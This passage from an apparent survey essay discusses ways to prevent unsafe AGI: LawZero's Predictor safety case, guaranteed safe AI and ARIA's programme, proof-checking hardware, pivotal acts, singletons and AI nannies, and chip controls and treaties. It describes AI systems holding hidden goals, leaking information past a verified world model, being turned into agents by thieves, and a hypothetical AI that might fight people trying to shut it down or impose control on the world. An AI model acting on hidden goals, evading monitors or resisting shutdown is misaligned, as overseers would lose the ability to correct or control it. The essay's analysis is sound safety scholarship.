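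The theorem is a few lines of algebra, and the hard part is showing that *R* and *C* are small. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could seriously harm 100 users only by misjudging 100 messages to each. If each of these 10,000 mistakes had a 1% probability and they were all independent, the probability of making every one would be 10 to the power of −20,000. They offer this figure only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. Independence would be a poor assumption anyway, because a single hidden cause, such as a goal that the network acquired by accident, could produce all 10,000 mistakes together. They reply that this pattern of mistakes remains rare whatever causes it, and that training contains no signal pointing towards it.

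That is plausible, but nobody can calculate *R* or *C*. Researchers could refute a claim that *R* is small by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar scores, but failing to find any would not prove it. The safety case also lists what the sorting of training data must achieve but gives no algorithm for doing it. The argument is careful, but LawZero has not yet shown that the system it describes meets the requirements.

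Its scope is also narrow. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that the argument covers hidden goals in the Predictor, but not deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or the safety of agents that people build around it. These exclusions matter at least as much as the theorem for preventing unsafe systems. In the toxin example, the Predictor had already calculated the 55% before the guardrail withheld it. Someone who stole the Predictor without the guardrail could keep adjusting the procedure until the answer was 95%. The thief could also turn the Predictor into an agent with any goal they chose, using a short program that repeatedly queries it for the action that would best advance that goal and then carries out the action.

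The Predictor could therefore prevent many accidents among people who use it as intended, and it might help them monitor less trustworthy systems. LawZero also argues that accuracy and safety reinforce each other in this design. If so, builders who want good predictions would have little reason to avoid it. But builders who want an agent will compare the design with other agents, and the safety case does not cover agents.

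### Proof instead of testing

Dalrymple and colleagues want stronger guarantees than testing or informal argument can provide. They point out that ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Testing can reveal failures but can't show that none remain. Even a million safe miles show only that a self-driving car was safe under the road conditions at the time. Other drivers might become more aggressive around such cars once they get used to them.

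The proposed alternative, *guaranteed safe AI*, has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then proves that the system meets the specification, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't, assuming the world model is right. Verification that produces a mathematical proof a computer can check is called *formal verification*.

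For an AI that balances an electricity grid, the world model would describe the power stations, lines, weather and electricity demand. The specification might require the chance of a national blackout to stay below one in ten thousand per year. The verifier would have to show that the AI stays within this limit under every pattern of weather and demand that the model allows. Since nobody can predict these exactly, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend that the model allow for more than is likely to happen, so that its errors are on the cautious side.

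A regulator could check the proof behind such a guarantee without trusting the company that supplied it. But the regulator would still have to ask for the proof, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that technical solutions are not enough unless the whole world implements them.

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried to put these ideas into practice through *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme that began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the lead author of the guaranteed safe AI paper. The programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Its political aim was to use this success to help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

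The technical plan changed first, because AI was improving faster than Dalrymple had expected. ARIA had intended to fund a team to train specialised AI for the programme. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general models would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities. ARIA therefore cancelled the competition and moved the £18 million set aside for it into open-source tools for mathematical modelling and verification. It also announced that Dalrymple would become an adviser and Nora Ammann would take over as director.

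The political aim has fared worse. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann wrote that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would instead work to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, where verified software can keep attackers out of critical systems. The programme is due to end in 2027.

Proof became easier sooner than ARIA had planned for, but the programme's leaders became less hopeful that governments would demand it in time. This is some evidence against the view that a good design will spread by itself, though it comes from only one programme, and a change of plan is not a test of the original idea.

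### Hardware that runs nothing else

In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) describe a plan for dealing with builders who don't want a safe design. It starts from *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula proposed in the 1990s. This is software that comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy a given specification. Tegmark and Omohundro would combine it with hardware that checks the proof and won't run any program without a valid one.

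The plan relies on proofs being hard to find but easy to check. Finding one can mean searching an enormous number of strings of symbols, but checking one only means confirming that each step follows the rules. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a checker for mathematical proofs written in only 300 lines of Python. People could rely on a chip with such a checker without understanding an AI program or trusting its author. The author could even be a hostile superintelligence, since no amount of intelligence makes a false theorem provable. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the programs and the proofs, but not the checker.

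The plan would also put checks into other dangerous equipment. Suppose terrorists want to use an AGI to design a virus, a laboratory to make it and drones to spread it. The chips in a data centre would not run an uncertified AGI. The machine that assembles the DNA would require its own proof of safety, and so would the drones. The attack would succeed only if every check failed. If there were four checks and each had an independent 10% chance of failing, the attack would succeed one time in 10,000. A flaw common to all four would make the attack much more likely to succeed.

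Unlike the off-switch design or the Predictor, this plan applies to Dr. Evil too. If he steals a safe system and removes the part that makes it safe, the altered program no longer has a valid proof, so the hardware won't run it.

The plan would require difficult work in computer science. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the verified programs will generally not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify easily. Instead, AI tools would extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. They concede that a system might already have to be an AGI to rewrite its own knowledge this way, and by then it could be too late. They hope separate AI tools with full access to the network can do this sooner.

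### Can anyone prove that an AGI is safe?

Some critics object that this kind of proof is impossible in principle. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Nor can any procedure determine, for every program, whether it will cause harm. Suppose a procedure could tell whether any given program would ever launch a missile. Someone could then take any program and run it inside a second program that prevents it from launching the missile itself, and that launches the missile if and only if the first program stops. Predicting whether the second program would launch the missile would then reveal whether the first one stops, which Turing proved no procedure can do for every program.

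This result concerns procedures that must give the right answer about every program. A proof-checking chip has an easier task because it accepts only programs that come with a valid proof and rejects all others, including many harmless ones. Builders can then choose designs they can prove things about. For example, a program that counts its steps and halts after a million will certainly stop, whatever else it does. Tegmark and Omohundro's example is seL4, the core of an operating system, for which people wrote both the code and proofs of its properties, though with "gargantuan effort". So undecidability does not rule out a provably safe AGI, but nobody has shown that a provable design could be capable enough to count as AGI.

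Tegmark and Omohundro overstate what the lack of a known proof shows. They cite Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and that a powerful AGI may well find it. But a proof can exist and be far too long for anyone to find, so failing to find one is weak evidence that a system is dangerous.

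Finding proofs has become much easier since 2023, when "Provably Safe Systems" listed four steps in producing proof-carrying code: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing code that meets it, and proving that the code does so. The paper described the last two as the really hard ones. The best result it reported was a system that proved 82.6% of the theorems in an existing library. By late 2026, AI systems were writing long machine-checked proofs of results that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. It is now much more plausible that AI could write and verify large programs quickly and cheaply, which would also reduce the extra time and money needed to use verified code.

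Ammann warns that it may be impractical to prove directly that a neural network will keep a power grid stable. One alternative is to train an AI to find a *certificate*, a mathematical object whose existence implies that the grid stays stable and which is far easier to check than to find.

Even with better proof-writing, people also have to decide what to prove. As the search for proofs scales up, Ammann writes, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine carefully. Tegmark and Omohundro report that for fifteen years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000. Engineers could have correctly proved that the missiles would launch only with the right code, even though that code was easy to guess. "Harm" is much harder to specify than a launch code. Bengio and colleagues remark that a definition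 of harm able to withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

The world model can also be wrong. For example, it might cover only a system's official outputs while the system leaks information through tiny changes in its power consumption. The proof would still be valid, but only for a world without that leak. Dalrymple and colleagues propose using several cautious models at once, and Ammann wants monitors that raise an alarm when observations stop fitting the model. These precautions work best when the surroundings are simple and trouble develops slowly enough for someone to react, as may be the case for a grid controller. An AGI that does scientific research and talks to millions of people would act in a far messier world, which its own inventions would keep changing.

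Even a perfect proof of safety has no effect on a chip that doesn't check it. Tegmark and Omohundro propose a global standard that would require every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware to build in the checks. Sensors would detect tampering and erase the cryptographic keys that the chip needs. Tegmark and Omohundro compare the system to drug approval, but with fully automatic enforcement. However, chips already in use don't have these checks, and a government with its own chip factory could leave them out. The hardware would automate enforcement against people who use the chips but not those who make them, so the standard would still need laws, perhaps with chip tracking and licensing, or somebody powerful enough to impose it without them.

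## Using the first safe system to prevent unsafe ones

The builders of the first safe AGI might be powerful enough to impose limits on everyone else. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2014) say people often forget that making some AGIs safe is not enough. A proposal for avoiding catastrophe also needs a way to make nearly all AGIs safe, or to keep the others from doing serious harm. People who favour a pivotal act would do this by using the first safe system before other builders catch up.

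### Yudkowsky's case for a pivotal act

In point 6 of *AGI Ruin*, on the MIRI website, Yudkowsky writes that success in alignment means aligning a system that can carry out one task large enough to prevent others from building an AGI that destroys the world. His usual example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that train and run most AI. He doesn't recommend this, but uses it because it mildly overestimates the power needed and because he thinks every real candidate is too far outside respectable opinion to discuss.

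Yudkowsky doesn't look for a gentler act because, he argues in point 7, no act is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to protect the world. The builders who must be stopped don't want to stop, and they are about as capable as the people trying to stop them. If a harmless AI could break this deadlock, people could probably break it now without AI. His example of a harmless act is having GPT-4 post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter to improve public debate. He thinks this would be "cool" but would not stop a rival from destroying the world six months later.

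The owners would therefore have to run a system that could kill everybody, and rely on its design to prevent that. Yudkowsky compares such a system to a nuclear core, which stays safe only while people actively maintain it. The owners also couldn't rehearse destroying the rest of the world's chips, because the rest of the world would notice the first failed attempt.

The evidence for point 7 is mostly that nobody has named a counterexample. One possible way around it is an AI that is excellent at a single useful task and poor at everything dangerous. *AGI Ruin* denies that such narrow skill is possible for tasks this hard. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* disagrees, because companies now pay for training in particular skills and their models improve much faster at those skills than at others. A commenter replied that such training can raise a skill only a little above a model's general level,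 and that models trained as software engineers also became good lawyers. Even if the commenter is wrong, a narrow system would help less here than in, say, medicine, because the ability to disable the world's AI chips is dangerous by itself.

Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, thinks the search for a single decisive act is misguided. Aligned systems could speed up alignment research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and take up the resources and opportunities that an unaligned AI would need to grow. Each would lower the risk without settling everything at once. How much these measures help depends on the number of builders. If they cut each builder's independent risk from 1% to 0.1%, the total risk would be about 0.5% with five builders, but still 39% with five hundred.

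### How dangerous the act could be and still be worth it

Yudkowsky sets a surprisingly low standard for the system that carries out the act. He would accept one with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. This makes sense only if the alternative is much worse, and we can use simple algebra to work out how much worse it must be.

Let *r* be the chance of catastrophe if nobody acts, and *q* the chance that the act itself causes one. If it doesn't, let *s* be the chance that it stops every other builder. Suppose also that a failed act leaves the remaining risk at *r*. The total risk with the act is then

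*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *s*)*r*

The act lowers the risk only if this is less than *r*, so *q* must be less than *sr* / (1 − (1 − *s*)*r*). The table gives the limit on *q* for an act with a 50% chance of success.

| Chance of catastrophe if nobody acts | Highest risk at which the act still helps |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3% |
| 40% | 25% |
| 95% | 90% |

People should accept almost no danger to prevent a catastrophe they think is unlikely, but should accept an extremely dangerous act if they think it is nearly certain. Much of the disagreement over pivotal acts comes from different estimates of that likelihood. Christiano makes the related complaint that Yudkowsky would rather take a route with an overwhelming risk of destroying the world than use ordinary political influence. He thinks this preference requires extreme confidence that politics will fail, and that Yudkowsky doesn't know enough about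 government to be that confident.

### Singletons and AI nannies

Destroying chips would delay unsafe AGI only until new ones were made. Someone would have to keep intervening to prevent it permanently. This could take the form of a *singleton*, which Bostrom (2005) describes in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its territory.

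A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine would each be a singleton. Even a moral code could be one, if its followers favoured each other and enforced the code so well that everybody else had a reason to join. A singleton need not run daily life. A superintelligent machine might enforce a few background rules, such as a ban on certain weapons, and people would hardly notice it.

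All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. The main danger is that a singleton might be bad. When a country is badly governed, its rivals can overtake it, its people can leave, and its neighbours can show what reform would look like. None of these checks would work on a bad singleton, and surveillance might keep it in power forever. Bostrom adds that creating a singleton by force could be costly and risky while its opponents still have significant power. One could also form by consent after a disaster, much as the League of Nations and the United Nations followed the two world wars. But an AGI disaster might leave no one to form it.

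The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a temporary version in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). He argues that people can't halt technology, that ever smaller groups can use it to do ever more damage, and that humans are becoming less able to keep watch. He also thinks a permanent ban would be undesirable and a friendly superintelligence is far beyond present science. So he suggests building something easier, an *AI nanny* that would protect humanity while people work out what to do next.

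The nanny would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge number of robots. Its goals would include preventing any technology that threatened its work. It would have strong inhibitions against changing its own goals or rapidly increasing its intelligence. It would also have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number Goertzel admits is arbitrary. His later article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* also considers a nanny that would permanently prevent superintelligence.

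This is milder than a permanent singleton because the nanny's term is limited, but Goertzel still imagines a powerful system, as far above humans as humans are above apes. According to *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making a nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of friendly AI. This is a serious objection to Goertzel's claim that the nanny would be easier to build. It matters less if a safe design theory already exists, since those problems would then largely be solved.

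Getting permission to install a nanny would still be a problem. Goertzel accepts that this would take either unusual cooperation among the most powerful governments or one party acting without everyone else's consent. But he also wants the nanny to avoid anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance. If a strong majority objected to being governed by a machine, a nanny that followed this rule could not govern them.

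### How the plan could make things worse

The AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks that planning a pivotal act does harm long before anybody can carry one out. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch (2022) asks readers to imagine running a company that intends to shut down every other AGI project by force. Force here includes sabotage and threats, even if nobody gets hurt.

Such a company would have to hire people willing to be hostile towards the rest of the world. Other institutions would not want to work with it. As it grew, its staff would trust one another less, since any newcomer with ordinary opinions might seem likely to betray the plan. Once the company had a powerful system, staff would feel pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves. Critch's follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, adds that the head of the company would have reason to fear its own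 developers, since people willing to break into other companies for the greater good might one day act against their own for the same reason.

Rivals who learned of the plan would fear for their property and possibly their lives, and would hurry to launch their own systems first. Suppose fifty builders each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of about 39%. Before any of them launches, one company attempts a pivotal act. The act has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe itself and, if it doesn't, a 50% chance of stopping all fifty builders. This lowers the total risk to about 28%. But if fear of the plan leads the builders to take twice the risk, or 2% each, the total is about 39% again, the same as without the act.

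Nobody has measured this effect, and Critch gives no example of a company that tried it, but Critch's predictions about how people would behave are plausible. A company could try to avoid the harm by keeping its intention secret, but staff leave and talk, and rivals may suspect a plan whether or not one exists.

Critch also finds a gap in the reasoning. He accepts that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe system. But he argues that it doesn't follow that the first company to build a safe AGI should destroy the others' hardware. Well before it builds one, the company could show influential outsiders what its systems can do, and those outsiders could help to regulate the technology. Critch agrees that humanity should have some means of shutting down an AI that is out of control, but he objects to AGI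 companies planning to build and use such a tool themselves.

Several commenters thought this missed the real disagreement, because people drawn to pivotal acts mostly don't believe outsiders will listen. One wrote that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan" and asked what good it does to call something the UN's job if nobody can persuade the UN to care.

### Sharing the work among many institutions

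In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch responds by separating the result from the way of reaching it. He imagines an "AI immune system" made up of far better computer security everywhere and a network of devices that can disable equipment running rogue AI. Installing this system would be a pivotal act if one company imposed all of it, but Critch would call it a *pivotal process* if many states and companies each built and installed a part. He thinks the process is safer because it doesn't change the whole world at once, and easier because nobody has to fear a single company with a plan for everyone.

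Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounds less frightening only because it is vague. Somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world, he said. He asked what would happen to countries that refused, and whether the people in charge could be trusted to remain friendly. He had chosen to talk about burning GPUs so that nobody could overlook how frightening such measures are.

He is right that dividing up the work does not remove the coercion. Other commenters also raised practical problems. A system able to recognise rogue AI would have to be complicated, and complicated systems are usually open to hacking. The system would also make mistakes, and a mistaken strike on equipment in another country could start a war.

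But Yudkowsky's questions have better answers when many institutions share control. A government can refuse to install its part until it has seen how the system works elsewhere. Courts and parliaments can limit its use, and no single owner can turn the whole network against everybody else. These protections also slow the process and give each participant a chance to block it. A shared process therefore suits a danger that people foresee years ahead better than one that arrives within months.

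### Who would have the right to do it

A safe design theory might guarantee that a system does exactly what its owner wants, but it would not give the owner the right to decide for everyone else. Christiano points out that a company strong enough to restrict the world's computers would also be strong enough to dictate a new world order. Governments would correctly see such a company as a threat to their existence, and he thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how strongly they would respond.

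Calling this a lack of legitimacy combines several claims, as a commenter on Critch's first essay objected. Critch agreed and changed his text. Three of those claims matter here. The practical claim is that people who have not consented will resist, perhaps before the act is complete. The legal claim is that breaking into other companies' systems and destroying their property is a crime. The moral claim is that billions of people would live under a decision in which they had no say, made by someone they could not remove.

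As the first owner's lead grows, the practical objection weakens but the moral one gets stronger, because a system powerful enough to make resistance hopeless would also leave nobody able to correct its owner's mistakes. Supporters can answer that people killed by an unsafe AGI would have no say either. That answer is strong if the danger is certain and using the system this way is the only way to avert it. However, the owner would judge whether both conditions hold, and has an obvious interest in the result.

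A reader commenting on Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* pointed out that good values in the AI would not be enough. If it correctly decided to sabotage dangerous projects, but most people didn't believe there was any danger, they would try to shut it down, and it would have to give up or fight them. The reader thought that it might become the most hated thing on the planet.

### If an attacker could win, why not a protector?

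The commenter who found a tension in Herd's scenario thought that if an attacker could win, a protector could too, because a successful attack is itself a pivotal act. Whoever attacks first and wins must also stop new AGIs from appearing, or one of them will eventually displace the winner.

Herd replies that decent people hesitate where ruthless ones don't, which raises the question of how much harm prevention would do. Preventing unsafe systems can be feasible but violent, and decent owners of the first safe system may delay until only a more violent approach would work.

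The commenter's argument holds for attackers who want to rule, because they need lasting control just as a protector does. It fails for someone who only wants destruction and has no reason to care which AGIs appear afterwards. Herd's reply also still holds, because an act that works may do more harm than a decent owner will accept. How much that matters depends on how risky the owner thinks waiting is. For example, an act might have a 10% risk of starting a nuclear war and a 50% chance of success otherwise. By the table above, an owner who puts the risk of waiting at 5% should refuse, but one who puts it at 40% has a reason to go ahead.

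This helps explain why Herd later expected the first owners to act after all, once the danger was obvious to them. But owners may not agree about the danger. If several of them could act alone, the unilateralist's curse applies here too. The owner who thinks waiting is most dangerous, or who is most hopeful about the act, decides for everyone.

Eli Tyre's *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* illustrates what it would mean for conflict to favour the more intelligent side. Tyre imagines two AIs fighting with drones, one with a "smartness" of 100 and the other of 150, and asks how many extra drones the less intelligent one would need to compensate. If it would need an enormous number, a small lead in intelligence decides wars, and Tyre thinks a pre-emptive act becomes more necessary. The act also becomes easier, because the first owner has that lead. If a few more drones would be enough,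 a company with the best AI and no army can't stop anybody, but a rogue system with few resources is also less of a threat. So the conditions that make the act necessary also tend to make it possible, as the commenter suspected, at least while the leader stays ahead.

### What the first owner would need

A pivotal act requires a long enough lead over rivals. In Yudkowsky's examples, rivals catch up six months to three years later. During that time the owner must confirm that the system is safe, plan the act, check the plan and carry it out. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* suggested that people might need months or years to understand a complex design for such an act, even if they could understand it in principle.

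By late 2026, several companies were releasing top models within weeks of one another. If their AGIs arrived equally close together, rivals would have their own before the first owner had finished checking its system. Release dates are only a rough guide, since a company can keep its strongest model private. A few weeks' lead might also be enough if AI could improve itself extremely fast. Christiano doesn't expect a threshold at which this becomes possible, and thinks AI systems will gradually get better at improving themselves, much as human researchers do. On that view, a pivotal act by a single owner looks unrealistic. A few leading owners might still act together, and Herd had some hope for this if their values were similar.

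The owner would also need a system that can be trusted with enormous power, which no company had in December 2026. METR's reassurance about Anthropic's models rested mainly on their limited capability, and a system capable of a pivotal act would not be limited in that way. A theory of safe design would let the owner build a system it could trust, but it would do less for everyone else unless it included a test that outsiders could run. With such a test, a company could show foreign governments that its system would shut down unsafe AI projects and do nothing more. Those governments would still need some assurance that the owner couldn't later replace it with a system that did more.

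Finally, somebody must be willing to act. Critch wrote in 2022 that the successful AI companies didn't favour pivotal acts. Two years later, a commenter on Herd's post saw no sign that any company was planning one, and thought it would be a big step for firms that generally obey the law. Governments seemed more likely to act, since they might see it as ordinary national defence. But the commenter noted that the United States did not stop the Soviet Union from building an atomic bomb, although doing so could have preserved the American monopoly. An attack might have started a war, and it is hard to know how far along a rival is. The commenter thought it unreasonable to be more than 80% confident that the US government would block every adversary's project in time.

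Unlike a company, a government also has the authority to stop projects, but only within its own borders. To stop projects abroad without force, it would need other states to agree to limits in advance, perhaps by treaty.

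## Preventing unsafe systems through law, treaties and control of chips

Governments could reduce the danger by keeping the number of builders small, even if no builder became more careful. In the earlier example, cutting the number from fifty to five would lower the total risk from about 39% to about 5%. A theory of safe design could lower the risk from each builder, but it wouldn't by itself limit their number.

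Bostrom gives the general argument for such limits in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, for beneficial inventions, or grey. A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks humanity has so far avoided a black ball by luck.

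### Easy bombs and hard bombs

Bostrom's main example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Suppose he had also realised that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard would want other physicists to stop publishing, but he could persuade them only by explaining why, which would spread the secret. If the government closed every physics department, some of the unemployed physicists would work out the reason. The police couldn't confiscate all the world's glass, metal and batteries. Sooner or later, extortionists and people who were merely curious would start destroying cities.

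Real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which governments can guard.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The condition has three features:

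1. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that are highly illegal.
2. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
3. People and states have many different motives, and a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this residual. That would be over 8,000 people worldwide, and the threat of punishment would not deter them. He proposes two remedies, and some technologies would require both. *Preventive policing* would let states stop almost anyone who began to prepare an act of mass destruction. *Global governance* would stop states themselves from using a dangerous technology or sheltering people who might use it.

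Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) is more sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance.

A theory of safe design would leave all three features in place. Bostrom similarly argues that caution by the first user of a technology helps little if "an onrush of incautious actors" follows. Prevention depends on whether AGI is more like the real bomb or the easy one. In 2026 it still resembled the real one in an important respect, because training the most advanced models took large numbers of scarce chips.

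### How governments could control AI through chips

A modern AI system learns by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Researchers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a simple calculation such as a multiplication. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) reports a correlation of over 95% between the amount of computation that goes into a model and its scores on standard tests.

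A company that wants to train a leading model needs thousands of specialised chips, and few firms can make them. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA designed the vast majority of AI chips in 2025, and the Taiwanese company TSMC made about 90% of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML made the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. China was starting to build its own supply chain, but inspectors could still have recorded most new AI chips by watching a handful of factories.

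Chips that companies have already bought are harder to count. A data centre with 100,000 of them uses so much space and electricity that it is hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably also find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that a cluster of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. Governments would have to look for small clusters through sales records, compulsory declarations and informants. They could also use the chips themselves, since a chip can work out its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from several known places. That is usually enough to tell which country it is in.

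Once officials know where the chips are, they can check how the owners use them. With the methods of 2025, chips had to exchange far more data to train a model than to run a finished one. Slow cables between the chips could therefore let an owner run a chatbot but not train a new one. The law can then set requirements for training runs based on the amount of computation they use. A small run might need no permission, a larger one might need a licence and an inspection, and the largest might be illegal.

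The amount of computation used to train a system is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. Scher and colleagues would prefer to set limits based on what a system can do, but nobody can reliably predict a system's capabilities before training it.

### Where three proposals draw the line

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, assumes that the great powers will keep developing AI. It proposes that they deter one another from seeking dominance and keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. Scher and colleagues at MIRI have drafted a treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre (2025), proposes a strict limit on computation to prevent superintelligence, and laws that would discourage companies from building full AGI until they can show that it is safe.

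The table gives the limits on training that the MIRI draft and Aguirre propose. The last column shows how long 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips would take to reach each limit, running at half their maximum speed in low-precision arithmetic.

| Training above | Proposed rule | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | MIRI draft: inspectors must approve the run | 17 minutes |
| 10^23 FLOP | MIRI draft: ban on further training of existing models | 3 hours |
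| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI draft: ban on training new models | 28 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | Aguirre: developers must report the run | 12 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | Aguirre: ban | 3 years |

The MIRI draft would ban training above a thousandth of Aguirre's limit. Developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that level by mid-2025. The draft would let people keep using these models but not train them much further. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computation is dangerous, and because better methods keep producing more capable models with the same amount.

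Aguirre's higher limit is mainly meant to stop superintelligence. In the chapter *How to not build AGI*, he concedes that a cap on computation is unlikely to prevent a dangerous AGI unless the cap is quite low. For AGI, he looks instead at whether a system combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Developers would need government approval before training a system strong in all three, and would have to make a safety case before releasing it. Aguirre would also limit the speed at which a system may run to 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly the full speed of 100,000 H100s. If a company trained a small model on a larger one's answers, he would count the computation used for both, so the company couldn't avoid the cap this way.

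*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a form of deterrence in which a state can expect sabotage if any rival believes that its AI project poses an unacceptable risk. This standard can adapt to new methods that need less computation, but a state may misjudge what its rivals will tolerate. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest a clearer international limit that would forbid publishing the weights (the trained parameters) of any model as skilled as an expert virologist.

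### How anyone would check

The MIRI draft requires the most demanding inspections. Within 120 days, each country would have to declare every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve any training run above 10^22 FLOP in writing, at the site, before it could start. They would see the code and the data, and allow only techniques on an approved list. The draft also restricts research on better training methods and chips. To enforce this, officials would interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations, and countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

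Inspectors could also demand to see a suspicious site within 24 hours, up to twenty times a year in each country. But an executive council would have to approve each inspection, and its first members, the United States and China, would each have a veto. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries continue to gather their own intelligence, and it forbids members to interfere with one another's satellites and other remote sensors.

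Aguirre would rely more on the chips themselves. A cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP per second, or about 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. Aguirre thinks existing chips have the features needed for a first version. Scher and colleagues are less optimistic, citing an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop controls secure enough to resist a capable state that was secretly trying to break them. Until then, they want inspectors in the building or the chips switched off.

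Hendrycks and colleagues propose licensing chip sales and requiring sellers or owners to report when chips are resold or moved. Officers would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, and tamper-evident cameras would monitor the chips between visits. These controls would be imperfect but good enough for their purpose, which is to keep large numbers of chips from terrorists and small hostile states. The great powers might check on one another with AI inspectors that read a project's code on site and report only whether it breaks the rules.

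### Who would enforce the rules

Aguirre proposes that the builder of a highly capable, general and autonomous system be liable for any harm it does, even if the builder was careful. In the worst cases, executives could face criminal charges. Liability gives companies a reason to avoid dangerous systems, but it won't deter people who don't care about being sued, and no court could compensate anyone after human extinction. Aguirre agrees that liability is not enough for large-scale risks. He also wants regulators to license dangerous projects and judges to have the power to halt them. Internationally, he proposes an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with export controls to keep advanced chips from countries that refuse to join.

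*Superintelligence Strategy* relies on states threatening one another. Hendrycks and colleagues call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to dominate the world with AI could expect rivals to spy on the project, then secretly corrupt its training, then openly attack its computers or power supply, and perhaps finally bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff already exists. They dismiss a voluntary pause because armies want the capabilities that would trigger the pause, and because a treaty without verification would be "toothless".

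The MIRI draft treaty would allow its members to use force. Members would normally begin with sanctions and an appeal to the United Nations Security Council. If those failed, a member could hack, seize or bomb the facilities of anyone trying to build superintelligence, including a country that had never signed. The other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 as a precedent.

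Such a strike would have much in common with a pivotal act. However, it wouldn't need the help of an advanced AI, several states would have agreed to the rules in advance, and the council would review it afterwards. These differences make it more legitimate but not necessarily safer. Bombing data centres in a nuclear-armed country outside the treaty could start a nuclear war.

The treaty would work only if both the United States and China joined. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped but did not enforce the rules elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

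### What a safe design theory would add

A regulator who can't tell a safe AGI from an unsafe one can restrict systems by size or ban them altogether. With a theory of safe design, regulators could instead license systems that meet a standard, much as they do with aircraft.

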